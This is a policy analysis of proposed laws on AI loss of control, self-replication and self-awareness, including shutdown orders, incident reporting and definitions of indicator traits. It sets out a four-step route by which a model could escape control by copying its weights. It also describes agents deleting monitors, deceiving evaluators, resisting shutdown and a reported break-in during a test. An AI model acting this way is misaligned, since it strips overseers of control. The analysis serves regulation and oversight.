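The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would impose immediate consequences for similar behaviour. It covers AI systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it offers such a system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

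Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report any of the bill's four kinds of "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

Covered incidents include sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction. The wording does not specify who interferes, so an employee who blocked a shutdown out of loyalty to a product would cause a covered incident even if the model did nothing unusual.

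The Kill Switch Act's definition also includes conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The thresholds in SB 53 are much higher, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, although SB 53 counts serious injuries and the Kill Switch Act counts only deaths. The autonomous attack that destroyed $400 million of payment records would qualify under the Kill Switch Act, even though it met none of the harm definitions in the state laws or the FRONTIER Act.

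The bill also covers a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The remaining kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Four examples follow:

- acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context"
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
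- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights

The reference to high stakes, which the bill does not define, excludes most of the trivial disobedience that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes. The example about weights applies as soon as a system gains access to its own weights, even if it copies nothing. This makes it an early warning, because a system that can read its weights may be able to send them to a computer its developer does not control.

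### Orders to slow or stop a system

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to respond in proportion to the incident. The required response could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, unlike the FRONTIER Act, which sets limits of 45 and 90 days.

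Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that corrected a trivial violation within 30 days of discovering it would owe nothing.

The bill's text is broader than its sponsors' description of it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the Secretary's power to issue orders as a way to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) similarly describes a loss-of-control scenario as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. The bill requires a death or a financial loss for only one of its four kinds of incident, and it has no general requirement that the action be risky. The Secretary could order a shutdown because a model hid a harmless action from its monitor, although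 the requirement of a proportionate response should prevent that.

In another respect, the power is narrower than the sponsors suggest, because a dangerous capability is not itself a covered incident. If a model is very good at hacking but hides nothing and does only what its developer and operators intend, the Secretary would have no incident on which to base an order. Yet Lieu's office cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a problem the bill addresses. It reports that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut those models down.

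Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post for the next Congress.

### Behaviour during tests

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so a good test may provoke the behaviour the bill describes. Without the exemption, companies that tested more thoroughly would have more incidents to report and a greater risk of a shutdown order, so they might test less.

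The exemption's boundary is unclear, however. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but it does not define "other structured testing". A company that lets a new agent manage its real payroll for a month while engineers score the results could call this a structured test, even though a mistake would affect real employees. The bill also does not explain how to treat behaviour that begins in a test but affects systems outside it. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The drafters were probably not thinking of that case, because the draft is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) indicates that the lawmakers cited the break-in only when they announced the bill ten days later.

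Representative Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican co-sponsor, had introduced a bill with a much narrower exemption a month earlier. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, excludes behaviour only if it arose solely from an evaluation designed to provoke it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. If a model deceived its evaluators during a test of its chemistry knowledge, the developer would have to report the deception, because the test was not designed to provoke it.

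This bill covers much of the same behaviour without using the term "loss of control". Developers would have seven days to report behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, deceive people, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. They would also have to report signs that a model was trying to send out its own weights, and certain dangerous capabilities, including the ability to speed up AI research without prompting. The government would therefore learn about a model with exceptional hacking skills even if the model had not yet misused them.

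Developers would also have to report near misses if success would have posed a serious risk to the public or to national security. This could apply to a model that tried to break into a power company and failed only because the company was replacing its computers that day. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, on the need to identify such risks "before incidents become bigger threats".

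A report under this bill would not lead directly to a shutdown. The government generally could not use it as evidence against the developer or as a basis for regulating the developer, although agencies could still act on the information to prevent a danger. These limits give developers less reason to hide an incident and make a broad definition less of a burden. Failing to report could still cost a developer up to $2 million a day.

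The two bills that define a "loss-of-control scenario" differ as follows.

| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems can meet the definition? | Any AI system, though the programme tests only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million |
| What must the system do? | Any one of seven listed things | Pursue a goal that the developer or operator did not intend |
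| Does ordinary disobedience count? | Yes | Only if it shows an unintended goal; the bill's example concerns high-stakes settings |
| Does access to its own weights count? | Only if it breaks a rule or meets another item | Yes, as a listed example, if unauthorised |
| Does a malfunction without a goal count? | Yes, if the system departs from its instructions | Probably not, though it could be another kind of covered incident |
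| Does the definition require harm? | Only in item G, on the more likely reading | No |
| Does behaviour during tests count? | Yes; tests are the main source of data | No |
| What follows legally? | Entries in test reports and advice to Congress | An incident report and possibly a shutdown order |

### Proving what goal a system pursued

The Kill Switch Act's definition depends on a system's goal, which nobody can observe directly. Developers do not write a modern model's goals into its code, so engineers have to infer them from its behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits several goals.

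Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent deletes the software that monitors it. The government might argue that the agent wanted to avoid supervision. The developer could reply that monitoring software costs money to run, so the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, but by a foolish method. A similar dispute could arise over the Hugging Face break-in. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the agents' objective was to cheat on a test rather than commit sabotage. Developers want their models to score well on tests, so a lawyer could argue that the agents pursued an intended goal by unacceptable means.

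The bill's examples might solve the problem for the government, because one of them is subverting a monitoring mechanism, which the hospital's agent did. But the words "including with respect to" introduce the examples, which suggests that they illustrate the pursuit of an unintended goal and are not alternatives to it. If so, the Secretary would have to prove both the subversion and the goal. Congress could remove the doubt by changing "including" to "or".

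The developer's intention can be just as difficult to establish. A company may have told its model to be helpful and obey the law without considering whether it could delete monitoring software to save money. The developer and the operator may also want different things. If the hospital had demanded savings by any means while the developer prohibited tampering with monitors, arguably only the hospital would have intended the goal. The bill refers to a goal "intended by the developer or operator", so the developer could argue that the hospital's intention was enough.

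Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong objectives, from pure malfunction, which involves no goal, and argue that either could lead to loss of control. For example, a software fault might make a model send thousands of contradictory commands to a power grid. This malfunction would easily fit the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, but the Kill Switch Act would probably cover it only if it caused enough deaths or damage, or involved concealment or interference with a shutdown.

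A goal can still be proved. Courts infer what people intended from what they did, and an agency could treat an AI system similarly. In the hospital case, investigators could start with the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. Many models also write out reasoning as they work. A note such as "remove the monitor before it reports this" would be powerful evidence, although written reasoning can omit or misstate what drove a decision. Training records could show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded the agent for avoiding supervision.

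Investigators could learn more by rerunning the same model in a copy of the hospital's system, changing one condition at a time. If the agent left the monitor alone once monitoring was free, cost was probably the reason for deleting it. If it still deleted the monitor, and did so most often just before breaking a rule, the government's explanation would be much stronger. The model might behave differently if it recognised the test, so investigators would need to repeat the experiment in realistic conditions.

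The Kill Switch Act would provide some of the means to do this. Homeland Security could subpoena documents and testimony, and a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of its operation). But that duty begins only with the order, which the Secretary cannot issue before determining that an incident has occurred. A company could take up to 15 days to report an incident, and in that time its systems might routinely delete the logs the Secretary needs to make that determination.

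## Self-replication as a named threat in law

A shutdown order works only if the company that receives it controls every computer running the AI system. If a model has started a copy of itself on someone else's server, that copy will keep running even if the company fully obeys the order. This is probably the main reason official texts in Europe, China and the United States name self-replication as a danger, even though a copy may never hurt anyone.

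Copying is also routine for software. Developers run thousands of copies of a popular model at once and let other programs start more when demand rises. A law about self-replication therefore has to distinguish routine copying from copying that puts a system beyond human control.

### From copying to loss of control

A system would have to complete four steps to escape control by copying itself. The first is obtaining its own weights. A customer-service agent uses its weights whenever it writes a reply, but the developer can store the file where the agent has no permission to read it. The AI Kill Switch Act's example about unauthorised access to weights covers this step. A model with published weights doesn't need unauthorised access, because it can download the file like anyone else.

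Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under two hours.

The system would then need computers. For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights generally have to fit in the memory of specialised chips. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so an uncompressed copy of the Llama model would need two such servers. A much smaller model could run on one gaming computer. The system could rent servers, which takes money and an account the hosting company will accept, or break into someone else's machines.

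The third step is to start a working copy, because a file of weights does nothing until software runs it. The system has to install that software and usually an agent program, which supplies the model's tools, instructions and notes on earlier work. Without those notes, the copy might have all the same abilities but no reason to continue the original's work.

Finally, the system has to keep copies running while people try to remove them. Server rent comes due, hosting companies notice stolen credit cards, and the owners of hacked machines wipe them. The system would have to hide, find more money, and start new copies at least as fast as people deleted the old ones.

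When a model has completed the first three steps, its developer has lost control of one copy, but a hosting company can still delete that copy in minutes once someone identifies the account. After the last step, if copies in several countries keep replacing one another, no single company or court can reach them all, and switching off the original no longer shuts down the system.

An agent can also multiply without moving its weights. It might open a second session through the developer's service and pass on its instructions and notes. Two agents would then be using the same weights on the developer's servers. Some people would call this self-replication, but the developer can still cut off both agents.

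### When copies spread and when they die out

Whether copies spread depends on how many further copies each one makes, on average, before somebody removes it. If that number is *r*, and the system starts with *N* copies, the expected number after *n* rounds is:

copies after *n* rounds = *N* × *r*ⁿ

The number grows if *r* is above 1 and shrinks if *r* is below 1. Starting with 32 copies gives whole numbers for five rounds.

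| Round | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 48 | 16 |
| 2 | 72 | 8 |
| 3 | 108 | 4 |
| 4 | 162 | 2 |
| 5 | 243 | 1 |

These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot while there are few copies. Suppose each copy has an even chance of making three more or none. The average is then 1.5, but a single escaped copy would have about a 62 percent chance of eventually leaving no descendants. With 32 copies at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is less than one in a million.

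The value of *r* also depends on the defenders. If a copy makes a new one every ten days and survives for 15 days, *r* is 1.5. If hosting companies find and delete copies after five days, *r* falls to 0.5, although the model is just as capable. Growth would also slow by itself as the copies used up the machines that were easiest to rent or break into.

Reporting deadlines matter more for this threat than for most others, since each day of delay can add copies. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, which in this example is long enough for the copies to spread even if the company notices the first one immediately. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would leave two days to find and remove a copy before its fifth day.

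Copying once is therefore different from uncontrolled spread. A model that makes one working copy has shown that it can complete the first three steps under the conditions it faced, but not that *r* is above 1. The copy is still a useful warning because it has the same ability to replicate. A legal definition could reasonably treat one unauthorised copy as a reason to report and investigate, and reserve the term "loss of control" for copies that people cannot remove.

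### The European texts

The risk of self-replication reached official documents through voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven American AI companies told the White House that their safety testing would give attention to models' capacity to "self-replicate". The G7 countries included the same risk in a voluntary code of conduct that October.

The EU AI Act also names self-replication in Recital 110, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. The recital lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". It lists unintended problems of control separately and does not explain how the two are connected. It also groups copying with training other models, which is a different activity. A model that trains a successor may produce something with new abilities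 and no shared weights, and a developer might do this deliberately and routinely.

Recitals help courts interpret a law, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they have no binding force. The Act's binding definition of systemic risk does not mention self-replication. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies that use a model. To act against a model because it can copy itself, a regulator would have to show that this ability meets the definition.

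The 2025 Code of Practice links self-replication to loss of control, which the recital does not. Its entry on loss of control lists self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and several other things from which the risk "may emerge". Another part treats the ability to self-replicate as a possible source of systemic risk. A company must therefore weigh this ability as evidence, but a model can have it without presenting an unacceptable risk.

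Loss of control is one of four risks that companies following the Code must always assess, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains. They estimate how likely and how severe it is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and, if it isn't, add protections and repeat the process. A company whose model could copy itself to an unprotected server in half of its tests could still release the model if it had secured the weights and could justify judging the remaining risk acceptable under its own criteria.

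Following the Code is voluntary, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the Act. According to the Commission's description of the Code, which the law firm Sidley reproduces, companies can rely on the safety chapter to meet that duty. The mention of self-replication therefore has more practical force in the Code than in the recital, even though the recital is part of an enacted law.

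### China's framework

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, described self-replication as part of an AI's attempt to gain power. It warns of "AI autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", and the same sentence also lists self-awareness, the pursuit of external power and an attempt to "seize control from humans".

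Obtaining resources and copying oneself are steps towards escape, and investigators could look for both in server logs. But a system could copy itself without being self-aware, as simple computer worms have done for decades. The sentence doesn't specify whether the items are stages of one process or separate warning signs. TC260 also classified the whole passage as an "ethical" risk, alongside discrimination and changing views on employment. The first measures it lists for ethical risks are filtering training data and checking outputs, neither of which would remove a copy from a rented server.

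The second version, released in September 2025, warns that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, "thereby creating risks of vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Here the contest for control results from the other developments, whereas the earlier version listed it beside them. The new wording is also more tentative, describing the leap as something that "cannot be excluded".

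The second version also added practical measures. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. These would work well against a system still on its operator's machines, but once copies were running elsewhere, the operator would also need a way to find them.

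Neither version is binding. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes the first as guidance. The government's announcement of the second, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee. But China may turn guidance into rules faster than the United States does. Sheehan and Singer note that only four months after releasing the first version, the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025.

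Ten days after the second version appeared, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework bases the grades on a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. The ability to self-replicate would affect a system's grade only if it were counted under one of those factors.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese literature also had no definition of "loss of control" for AI. It proposed two senses, one in which a system fails to operate by its rules or as people wish, and one in which people lose the ability to manage it. The difference matters for self-replication because a developer could be unable to manage a copy on an unknown server even if the copy followed every instruction the developer gave it.

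### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions self-replication once, in its instructions for a plan that the Energy Department must send to Congress. The plan would have to summarise what testing had revealed about "self-replication capabilities" and other abilities, including weaponisation and automated AI development. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario does not mention self-replication.

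The bill doesn't define the phrase. A tester could apply it to a model that completed all four steps, or to one that only copied a file of weights from one folder to another when asked. Two laboratories using different meanings could report success rates of 5 percent and 95 percent for the same model. The department could avoid this by reporting each step separately, which would also show Congress where safeguards were still working.

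The missing definition does little harm because the bill is only a proposal and would mainly produce information. An escape could still count as a loss-of-control scenario, since a model that copied itself without permission would almost certainly break a rule or exceed its intended scope.

As part of the plan, the department would also have to outline proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The bill does not link this monitoring to self-replication, but the monitoring could prove more useful against copying than the plan's reference to it. An unauthorised copy of a large model has to run on somebody's chips, and a sudden unexplained load on a group of servers could reveal it.

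### Copying by people in New York's bill

The New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), A3356, addresses a similar fear but concerns copying by people. The bill would require licences for "high-risk" AI systems and make it a crime to "uncontain" one. A system is uncontained when so many individuals have reproduced critical parts of its source code that it is "practically impossible to prohibit or control its usage using existing technology".

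According to the bill's findings, once someone creates the code for a very dangerous system, people outside New York and the United States may obtain it, and no American law could then prevent them from misusing it. The bill treats this as a reason to prohibit anyone from developing some systems.

This definition describes the end of the process better than the texts on self-replication do, because it requires copying on a scale that makes control impractical. But the word "individuals" seems to exclude copies that the system makes, so a model that started 10,000 copies of itself without human help would arguably not count as uncontained. The definition also refers to source code, but a modern model's abilities lie mostly in its weights. The code that runs a model may be short and already public, so a court would have to decide whether weights are a critical part of "source code".

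The penalties would fall on people who work for the developer. Wilfully uncontaining a high-risk system without written permission would be a class E felony, which carries up to four years in prison in New York, and doing so negligently would be a misdemeanour. For systems that affect financial markets, and for those the bill prohibits, even negligent uncontainment would be a class C felony, which carries up to 15 years. Negligently uncontaining a stock-trading system could therefore bring a much longer sentence than doing the same with a system that controls a city's water. People who did not know of the risk would not be liable.

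Whether a developer had committed the crime would depend partly on how many other people copied its code. If two companies published similar code on the same day, and 50,000 people copied the first company's code but nobody copied the second's, only the first system would be uncontained. The bill doesn't specify how many copies make a system uncontained, so neither company could know the threshold in advance.

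The definition of "high-risk" is broad enough to include medical diagnosis and targeted advertising. If a university published a tool for reading X-rays and thousands of hospitals downloaded it, the university could have uncontained a high-risk system, even though it published the tool to be widely used. It would have needed the state's written permission before publishing.

The bill would also let officials act before the copying was complete. New York's secretary of state could suspend a licence for up to 30 days, without a hearing, if there was a substantial risk of a system becoming uncontained. Every licensee would need controls that could stop its system indefinitely. Where the code is public, the bill treats the platform hosting it as the operator, but a platform can only delete its own copy and cannot stop copies people have already downloaded.

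A3356 has not become law. LegiList's *A 3356* lists it as still in the Assembly's science and technology committee, with its latest action in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* shows that a bill with the same title also ended the previous session in committee. The legislature adjourned in June after moving away from regulating developers and towards regulating particular uses of AI, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. A3356 will lapse when the two-year session ends this month.

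### Why the two kinds of copying need different rules

When people spread a model, the law can regulate them directly. It can require permission to publish the weights, punish theft, and threaten penalties for breaking the rules. Most of these measures have to work before publication, because nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. After publication, a person or company is still running each copy, and a court with jurisdiction can order them to stop if it can find them.

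Publication can also be deliberate, lawful and useful. Researchers study published models and small companies build products with them, so a single download is not evidence of danger. The legal question is whether the benefits justify giving up control of the copies, and the answer may depend on what the model can do.

When a system replicates by itself, no person decides to make each new copy, and a prison sentence does not deter software. The law has to work through the people and companies around the system. Developers can restrict access to the weights and test whether a model can get past those restrictions. Hosting companies can check who is renting large numbers of chips, and can close accounts quickly once a developer reports an escape. A single unauthorised copy deserves attention because it shows that at least one of these protections has failed.

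Some protections work against both theft by a person and copying by the model itself. The EU's Code of Practice uses one definition for the removal of weights by either, and it lists models that steal their own weights as insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees. This makes sense for security, since the same measures can stop a dishonest engineer and an AI agent. Once the weights are out, the two cases need different responses, because police can arrest the engineer, while an agent's copies may keep multiplying until somebody finds each one.

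These definitions are hardest to apply when a person tells a system to replicate itself. Suppose a criminal downloads a model with published weights, gives it a stolen credit card and tells it to make as many copies of itself as it can. Under A3356, only one individual has reproduced the code for this purpose, however many servers the model reaches. The Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. If the criminal counts as the operator, the model is pursuing a goal that its operator intended.

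## Self-awareness, ambition and sentience in legislation

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, worries more about an AI with aims of its own than about one that copies itself on a criminal's orders. He has argued for years that the gravest danger is a machine that becomes aware of itself and wants to survive, and he has proposed writing those traits into federal law.

By contrast, bills in Ohio and Missouri would declare that no AI system is sentient or self-aware, largely so that companies cannot avoid liability for harm by blaming the AI.

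### From a tool to a "creature"

Sherman's interest in the subject predates ChatGPT. In September 2021, his *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2021) proposed adding the words "(including AI safety and control)" to a draft before the House science committee. He explained his reasons at length in a House speech on 28 April 2023.

Sherman (2023) argued in *Issues of the Day* that AI is, for now, a tool like fire or writing. He said people will misuse it to invade privacy or wrongly refuse loans, but society has dealt with such problems before. His concern was the second half of the century, when AI might know that it exists and have "volition" and "ambition". By ambition he meant a desire to survive, perhaps to propagate, and to change the world in order to survive.

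Sherman argued that a machine becomes dangerous when it combines great intelligence with a will to survive, which evolution gave to cockroaches but engineers had not yet given to computers. He said that even the largest computer, if told it would be unplugged and sold for parts, would help calculate the price, while the smallest insect tries to avoid being stepped on. He therefore saw genetic engineering as a rival danger, because it starts with animals that already have a survival instinct. He proposed spending 10 percent of all AI research money on preventing and monitoring for self-awareness, volition and ambition, and perhaps for an AI's awareness that people were monitoring it.

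Office of Congressman Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a bill that would create a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and the formation of independent goals in AI. The bill concerns the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. Sherman developed it in consultation with Nate Soares of MIRI, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 Sherman expected the problem after 2050, but his office now cites predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years, and argues that public research is urgent.

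A research programme can start with vague terms, because clarifying them is part of the research, but preventing a trait is harder without a test for it. For example, a developer could train a model never to describe itself as self-aware, but that might change only what the model writes.

The office's announcement gives no bill number or statutory wording. Sherman's amendments to the annual defence bill show more precisely how he would define these traits.

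### The definition that amendment 159 would widen

Sherman submitted two amendments in June 2026, with drafting-file numbers 158 and 159. The first, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force. It urges the government to work with frontier AI companies on research into controlling the traits that the NIST programme would study.

The second, also titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), would change a legal definition. It identifies the passage only by page and line, but the term being defined is very probably "covered AI vulnerability" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Amendment 159 removes a closing quotation mark and a full stop, then adds text beginning "Such term also includes". The definition of a covered AI vulnerability ends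 with those marks, and its subject fits the amendment's.

The term belongs to a proposed Pentagon programme for reporting problems with military AI. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the programme as the first of its kind. The current defence bill defines a covered vulnerability as a weakness or "systemic issue" in an AI system that could affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. The Secretary of Defense would require prompt reports of these vulnerabilities, and an official would decide whether each one needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. A department-wide response would require a corrective plan, and the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place before it continued using the system.

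Amendment 159 could therefore interrupt the use of a military system, but it would not fine anyone or regulate chatbots the Pentagon does not use. The programme also emphasises reporting without punishment and protects people who report in good faith.

Submitting an amendment to the House Rules Committee does not guarantee a vote on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the rules for debate allowed 320 floor amendments, and the House passed the defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed eight days earlier.

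### Threats to government and human control

Amendment 159 would expand the definition of a vulnerability to include any "artificial intelligence process that may possess" features from one of four groups. The existing definition covers a flaw in a system, but under the amendment a whole system could count as a vulnerability because of traits it might have.

Branch A covers the capability to threaten the continuity of government or the chain of command, or to cause a widespread loss of human control over advanced AI, critical infrastructure or essential government functions. It requires no self-awareness or ambition. For example, a simple fault in an AI system that routes orders between commanders could break the chain of command.

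However, the branch refers to what a system could do, regardless of how likely it is to do so. A cyber weapon that could disable a power grid would probably qualify even if it had never disobeyed an order and the Pentagon had bought it for that capability.

### Self-awareness

Branch B covers "indicator properties" of self-awareness, which are observable features that serve as evidence of a trait nobody can measure directly. Its two examples are the capacity "to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time" and "self referencing consciousness".

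Engineers can often check whether a system has an internal model of itself. A military drone, for example, may track its own position, remaining fuel and rotor damage, and adjust its flight accordingly. This self-model could make it a covered vulnerability, even though a drone without one would be more likely to crash. Few people would worry that a definition based on consciousness would cover a harmless drone, but scientists have no agreed test for whether any machine is conscious.

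### Ambition

Branch C covers signs of ambition, including misalignment, recursive self-improvement, hacking, and verifiable deception in pursuit of "uncontrollable goals". Hacking is an odd item to include in a defence bill, because a military system that breaks into an enemy network on orders shows skill and obedience rather than ambition.

A misaligned system pursues the wrong aims, but those aims need not be ambitious. For example, a model rewarded for high user ratings may learn to flatter people. A company might also use entirely obedient models for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Deception is better evidence of ambition, since a deceptive system is probably hiding a plan. But an investigator would also have to show that the deception served an "uncontrollable" goal, which raises the same problem of proof as the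 Kill Switch Act.

The listed abilities are not good evidence of ambition, because many AIs could have them without being ambitious. The best defence of the list is that an ambitious AI would plausibly need some of these abilities. It might hack other computers to gain resources, deceive people who could stop it and improve itself to become more powerful.

### Self-preservation

Branch D covers signs of "instrumental goal presentation, self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, or shutdown avoidance". "Presentation" is probably a slip for "preservation". An instrumental goal is one that helps to achieve something else. Suppose the army tells an AI agent to keep a depot supplied for a year. The agent cannot finish if somebody switches it off or changes its goal partway through, so it has a reason to resist both even if it has no interest in its own survival.

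This weakens Sherman's comparison of the computer with the cockroach. A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid being unplugged, because almost any long task gives it a reason to stay on. The computer that helped to price its own parts lacked this reason because it had no other task to finish.

Branch D is the easiest of the trait-based branches to apply because testers can announce a shutdown and record what the system does. Under the defence bill, it is already a reportable incident when a system fails to obey an operator's command to disengage. Branch D would extend reporting to systems that show signs of such behaviour beforehand.

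### What researchers mean by indicator properties

The phrase "indicator properties" is best known from research on consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues asked how to tell whether an AI system has experiences. They distrusted tests based on behaviour alone, because a language model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any.

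They looked instead at how a system works inside. They assumed, for the sake of the inquiry, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some philosophers deny. They then reviewed several scientific theories and worked out what each would require of a conscious machine. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that the brain has many specialised systems working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" of limited capacity broadcasts it to all of them. They drew four indicators of consciousness from this theory, including the workspace and the broadcast, and 14 from the whole review.

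No single indicator proves that a system is conscious, but a system with more indicators is a stronger candidate. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system in 2023 was a strong candidate, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building systems with these indicators.

Amendment 159 borrows the phrase and the general idea of using observable evidence for a hidden trait, but omits most of the method. The researchers derived their indicators from theories of consciousness, whereas the amendment cites no theory connecting hacking with ambition. Several of its indicators are also outward behaviours, which the researchers considered weak evidence. Its example of an internal self-model comes closest to their approach, since one theory they used concerns a brain's model of its own attention. But the researchers meant a specific kind of model, and a drone that only monitors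 its own fuel level would not qualify.

The number of indicators required makes a large difference. Amendment 159 requires only "one or more". Suppose testers use ten indicators, each of which appears in 5 percent of harmless systems, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless system shows at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

If the definition required at least three indicators, the chance would fall to about 1 percent, but testers would miss more of the systems they were looking for. The amendment broadens the definition further by covering a system that only "may" have an indicator. Many false alarms might be acceptable in a reporting programme if they helped catch a rare dangerous system, but they would be much harder to justify if the same wording led to a ban.

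### Whether sentience bears on danger

Butlin, Long and colleagues wanted to know whether a system might have experiences, which could matter for how people should treat it, whereas Sherman wants to know whether it might threaten people. The main criticism of his approach is that answering one question reveals little about the other.

An AI system can escape human control without feeling anything. People could tell that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without knowing whether the agents were conscious. A sentient system might also be harmless. Mice can suffer, but they do not threaten the chain of command. Sherman's cockroach values its survival as much as any creature could, but a person can easily stop it. An AI with experiences might only predict the weather and stop whenever somebody asked.

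A definition based on sentience would therefore be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. It could also delay the response to an escaped system. If an official had to establish that the system was sentient before acting, its developer could call expert witnesses on both sides of a question that philosophers have not settled in centuries.

Supporters of Sherman's approach can reply that the terms need not refer to feelings. Self-awareness could mean that a system has accurate information about itself and uses it to choose actions. Some dangerous behaviour requires this ability. A model needs some information about when a monitor is on to evade it reliably, and it must be able to recognise tests to behave well in them and badly afterwards. Sherman's 2023 suggestion to check for an AI's awareness of being monitored fits this definition well. Testers could give a model the same task with and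 without clues that it is a test, and compare the results.

Self-preservation can be defined similarly, for example as acting without instructions to make one's own shutdown or modification less likely. Testers could give an agent a long task, announce a shutdown halfway through and count how often it interferes with the shutdown. They could then repeat the experiment with a second agent ready to take over the task. If the first agent stopped interfering, it had probably been protecting the task. If it still interfered, testers would need another explanation, perhaps that it was imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being shut down. Either way, a regulator would have reason for concern without needing to decide whether the agent was afraid.

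This reply is more convincing about self-preservation than about self-awareness. An AI model that can predict its own mistakes might warn a doctor that it cannot read a particular scan, so self-knowledge that helps a system deceive people can also make it more honest and useful. Self-awareness would be a poor trigger for a shutdown order but a good reason for more careful testing, since high scores on safety tests mean less if the model can recognise a test.

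Sentience could still matter indirectly. A system that suffered might have a reason to resist its developers, even if they never intended to give it one. But officials would need to know about the resistance and the system's abilities, and they could study both without first proving that the system suffers.

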